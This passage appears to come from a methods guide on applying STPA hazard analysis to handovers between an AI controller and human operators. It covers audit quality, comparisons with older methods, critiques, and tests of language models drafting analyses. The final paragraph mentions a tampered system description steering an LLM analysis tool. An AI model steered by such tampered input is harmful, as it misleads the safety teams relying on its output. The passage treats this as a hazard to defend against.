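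UCA-G3 is the closest to a handover. As with the reactor, the analyst needs to calculate how long it will take for the line to overload and how long an operator takes to find and carry out a plan unaided. There may be hours to spare if the overload is forecast for tomorrow, but only minutes if a line has just failed. Operators will probably also need more time as manual planning becomes rarer, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. TenneT could measure this by asking operators to plan in a simulator without the tool, once when the tool is new and again after a year or two of daily use.

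## Judging whether an analysis can be relied on

An STPA can have numbered tables and the right vocabulary and still be a poor analysis. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, a talk at an MIT workshop (Thomas and Young, 2026), describes an audit of one such analysis. A government had paid a team of talented engineers for several years to apply STPA to an important information system, but had not gotten the results it expected. The auditors compared the work with SAE J3307, an industry standard for what an STPA has to include. Of the 70 items on their worksheet, the team had fully addressed none, mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten and not addressed 57. The other two did not apply. The engineers had used STPA's terms but skipped most of the analysis those terms refer to.

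Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality checks. The team also had no standard to follow at first, since SAE didn't publish J3307 until March 2025. But Thomas helped develop STPA, and if every disappointing analysis is blamed on poor execution, no result can count against the method. An audit is fairer if the reviewer sets the criteria before seeing the findings.

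### A checklist for handover analyses

J3307 applies to any STPA. The checklist below adds faults that matter in a handover, based on the steps of the running example.

| Fault | Sign of it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing modes | One diagram covers AI mode, manual mode and the transfer, or start-up is absent | A diagram for each mode, with the arrows that change who is in control |
| Unsafe control actions without context | "Operator takes over too late" | The state of the plant, and a time measured from a stated event |
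| Controllers studied only one at a time | No entry mentions both the AI and the operator | The combinations, including gaps between one stopping and the other starting |
| Scenarios that stop at "operator error" | The remedy is nearly always training or a reminder | The reason the action looked right to the operator |
| No operators consulted | Every name on the team list is an engineer's | Interviews or simulated takeovers with people who do the job |
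| Constraints nobody can test | "In good time", "clearly", "adequate" | A pass mark, a test and a person responsible |
| Time limits without a source | Round numbers for X and Y | A timeline from the fault to the hazard |
| No AI version | The analysis has a date but the AI has no version number | The version, and which changes would reopen the analysis |

A reviewer with little time can pick one serious loss and follow its links down to a test, then pick an unrelated test and follow its links back up. A broken link in either direction shows where to look more closely.

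Regulators have found that reviewing an STPA takes some preparation. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that taught the method to about 60 staff at the US nuclear regulator. At the end of the seminars, the staff could find common mistakes in sample hazards, diagrams and unsafe control actions. But they listed much that the agency still lacked, including criteria for judging whether analysts were competent and results were sound. They also wanted constraints to be "unambiguous and consistently verifiable", because a tester cannot derive a test from a vague one.

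In a 2023 follow-up study, an NRC team spent five months analysing a reactor protection system, using documents from a withdrawn reactor design. Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, report that there was a large volume of documents, but that they did not explain the operators' actions well enough for the team to model those actions accurately. The effect is visible in one worksheet, where the "too late" entry for an operator who bypasses a safety trip is that the operator forgets the required checks. This is a possible cause, but it doesn't identify what comes too late. In the next column, the analyst notes that they have not found the reasons for the checks in the documents.

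Vague entries in the operator's rows may therefore mean that the analysts had no better information. If so, rewording the table won't help. Someone has to talk to the operators or, for a plant that doesn't exist yet, write down how they are supposed to run it.

### How STPA compares with older methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, University of Stuttgart) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. Twenty-one students were randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, using a different method each time. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to work out safety requirements. This produced nine group reports, three for each method. The table gives the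 averages.

| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

STPA's share of the requirements was about a third larger than FMEA's, and it took about a quarter more time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

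The measures probably favour STPA a little. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but the three shares add up to 100 per cent, so it compares the lengths of the lists and can't show how many dangers all three methods missed. The types of requirement come partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which favours a method built around those flaws. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also counted requirements without rating their importance. However, the STPA groups used nearly all their two hours and might have found more with extra time. The result is reasonable evidence that beginners write longer and slightly more varied lists with STPA, but it is weak evidence about experienced teams.

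*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for VTT, compares the same three methods and HAZOP without an experiment. In Teikari's comparison, fault trees can give probabilities but offer no guidance on which events to analyse, and FMEA relies on the analysts to think of the failures. HAZOP helps analysts with guide words but needs a fairly large team. STPA can start while a design is still changing, but it needs more expertise in the method and a lot of information about the system.

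Teikari also collected earlier comparisons, with mixed results:

- The US Electric Power Research Institute tried several methods on a real reactor design. Only STPA found the scenario behind an accident that had already happened there, which the analysts did not know about.
- At Canada's Darlington nuclear plant, STPA found more hazards and causes in a shutdown system than an earlier FMEA had, but none of the additions was particularly significant.
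- For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found every cause in the existing fault tree and added others, such as delayed commands and delayed feedback.

The spacecraft result is encouraging because delays matter a great deal in handovers. But Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013) point out in *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* that analysts who have seen an earlier study need to find only one more hazard to beat it. They could not rule out such prior knowledge in the comparisons they looked at, and they knew of no double-blind comparison. They worked at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that MIT runs, and were reviewing an STPA by an MIT team for the FAA. They were not on that team, but their laboratory had a contract with it.

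The fertiliser-plant study was a fairer test, but HAZOP was already known to have missed something there. The NRC workshops had the same problem, because the organisers chose two real nuclear systems with flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked. Groups of two to eight people applied STPA to these systems and found such flaws. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports similar success by about 20 specialists from five aviation bodies, who also worked on real systems with known problems. These exercises show that newcomers can use STPA to find things that professionals missed, but they don't show how often STPA itself misses something.

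### Does finding more scenarios prevent accidents?

None of these comparisons measured accidents. An extra scenario prevents an accident only if someone changes the design because of it and the change works without creating a new danger. At Texas City, nobody acted on what the audits found. Thomas and Young warn that "long spreadsheets are not enough" and advise teams to present the most relevant findings to the people who can act on them.

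Accident records are unlikely to show soon whether STPA prevents accidents. Suppose plants of a certain kind have one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation. A hundred such plants would have one accident per decade on average, so a decade of records would be too little to show whether STPA had halved the rate. Companies that choose STPA may also be more careful in other ways, so a lower accident rate among them might not be due to STPA.

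Harkleroad and colleagues suggest simulating a system with and without the constraints that STPA produced, but they had seen no such experiment by 2013. This would work well for the reactor. Testers could run the same faults with an AI that stops adjusting the water when the operator presses "take control", and with one that keeps adjusting it until the operator enters a flow. If the second version keeps the pressure within its limit more often, the constraint has value, at least for those faults.

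Expert opinion is weaker evidence. Most specialists in the FAA project believed that STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current methods. But they gave that opinion years after investigators had explained the aircraft's two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

### Common objections

The FAA's safety process requires an estimate of how likely each risk is, and STPA doesn't supply one. Harkleroad and colleagues accept that STPA isn't designed for this, and recommend using it alongside probabilistic methods. They also see an advantage, because an analysis that estimates no probabilities can't underestimate them. That is true, but teams still need some way to rank what they find. Probabilities can help where there are good records, as there may be for the relief valve, but they can't yet help with operators working with a new AI.

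Critics also point out that no one can prove an STPA complete. The MIT team analyzed a tool that suggests speeds to air traffic controllers to help them keep aircraft properly spaced, and apparently missed the possibility that the new advice would cover other information on the screen. In principle, an analysis is complete if the first list of hazards is complete and analysts divide each hazard without leaving anything out, but only experts can judge whether they have. Other methods have the same difficulty with all but the simplest systems.

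A plant can at least estimate how many scenarios an analysis has missed by giving the same task to two teams that don't communicate. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is 60, and the two teams together have missed about ten. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the scenarios that are hardest to find. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations.

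The results of an STPA can vary with who does the analysis. Harkleroad and colleagues found the early steps fairly repeatable but could not see how the MIT team had reached some of its final requirements. One set a precise accuracy for the position signals that aircraft broadcast without showing how the figure was derived, and another came from the requirements for a different system. The NRC project found that teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results, which casts doubt on Teikari's view that one analyst is enough. Thomas's fixed wording for loss scenarios and the J3307 standard both came later and may have reduced the variation, but neither can make up for gaps in the analysts' knowledge of the plant.

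One practical objection to STPA is the amount of work it takes. The speed-advice study identified 43 unsafe control actions and nine general constraints. Each constraint would expand into 30 to 60 specific requirements, or roughly 270 to 540 in all. Many would overlap, and STPA had no direct way to find duplicates, spot contradictions or separate new requirements from ones that already applied. A narrower scope reduces the work. According to Thomas and Young, the US Air Force took one to two weeks to train people and apply STPA before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. The fertiliser team was quicker with STPA than its counterpart was with HAZOP, but the Stuttgart students took longest with STPA. Experience may explain part of the difference. Harkleroad and colleagues thought people could learn the basics in days or weeks but might need months or years to master the method.

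STPA's vocabulary can also cause trouble. "Controller" is a broad term in STPA, but in air traffic control it means a particular job, and in a refinery it often means the device that runs a control loop. "Hazard" is worse, because process engineers often use it for the dangerous substance itself. Harkleroad and colleagues had seen new users apply STPA incorrectly because they used "hazard" inconsistently. The MIT team avoided the confusion over "controller" by using "control agent" for the general sense. A control-room team could do the same, or agree on a one-page glossary before the first meeting.

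### Systems that reorganise while running

In *STPD* (2026), usability specialist Avi Harel makes a more basic criticism. Harel argues that STPA relies on engineers to foresee most hazardous scenarios during design, which is unrealistic when AI changes its behaviour and controllers understand the situation differently. Fixed control loops fit such systems poorly, and analysts can't check every state because the number of states grows exponentially.

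One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire incident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit, which reset the unit and changed the target position to the unit's own location. The unit's mode no longer matched what its users were doing, even though the unit had not broken down.

Harel proposes an extension called STPD (system-theoretic process design). Engineers define a limited set of operating scenarios, such as start-up or manual control. The running system keeps a record of the current scenario and checks that every controller is following it. If controllers disagree, or the situation fits no scenario, the system moves to a safe mode.

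The criticism is fair for an STPA with a single diagram, but less convincing against the extensions for changing authority. The 2013 air traffic study did not demonstrate switching between forms of control, but Kopeikin's nine interactions and STPA-Teaming now address it. Drawing a separate diagram for each mode also avoids relying on one fixed loop.

These extensions still cover only changes somebody thinks of. Suppose a technician at the AI's developer logs in remotely during an upset and changes the reactor's temperature target. If no diagram includes remote access, the analysis will miss this change, but a check in the running system could detect that the target had changed without a command from the desk.

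Harel's method also requires foresight, because someone has to define the scenarios and choose the safe mode. Harel wants normal operation to stop during a change of scenario until every component confirms the new one. Applied literally to a handover at the reactor, this rule could recreate the gap in which nobody adjusts the water. Harel acknowledges that the theory still needs formal development and testing. One part is easy to adopt now. The operator's desk, the AI and the conventional controller could each report who is in control, with an alarm if their reports differ for more than a second or two.

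### Drafts by language models

Much of the effort in STPA goes into writing hundreds of similar entries, which looks like suitable work for a language model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that models should be easier to use in STPA than in an open-ended analysis, because STPA has small, clearly defined steps with traceable links. Tests so far partly support this.

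In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, along with losses, hazards and examples from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

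The second score is hard to believe. The list of hazards included several from other systems, and the raters passed all 22 scenarios about those hazards. In one, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the ratings by noting that a loss scenario may link to a hazard without going through an unsafe control action. That is true, but the hazard should still belong to the system under study. The raters may have checked each scenario only against the list they had. A real team that did the same could fill its analysis with well-written scenarios about the wrong system.

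GPT-4o did better at checking links between losses and hazards. Across 75 pairs, it found every link in the handbook and suggested others. At least one of these looks like an omission from the handbook, since exposing a non-patient to radiation could injure that person.

Other results are weaker. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the models' output was correct. In October 2025, *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, by Martins, da Silva and colleagues, described a small model they had trained to extract losses, hazards and constraints from descriptions of planned systems. About 80 per cent of what it extracted was correct, but it missed about one item in five. Of the 134 documents in their data, 99 were AI-generated, so real ones may be harder. They also built a second program that detects incorrect sentences with 89 per cent accuracy. It can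 help find errors in the extracted items, but it can't find missing items because it only checks the sentences it is given.

Today's leading models are far more capable than those in these tests, so their error rates are probably lower. However, Raeisdanaei and colleagues did not measure what GPT-4o left out, so the tests don't show how common omissions are. An analyst who reads 50 sensible entries about late takeover requests may not notice that none covers the AI and the operator adjusting the water at the same time. A fluent draft can make such a gap harder to notice because it looks finished.

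Analysts can guard against this by writing their own entries for a few control actions before they see the model's. If the model's list is missing several of theirs, it probably has gaps elsewhere too. Using a second model as the independent team is less reliable, because models trained on much of the same text may overlook the same things.

The software around the model also needs checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards such as an unlogged request to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A reviewer should therefore ask which version of the model the team used, what instructions it had, and which entries people added, changed or deleted. If people deleted many entries but added none, they probably checked the draft for mistakes but not for gaps.
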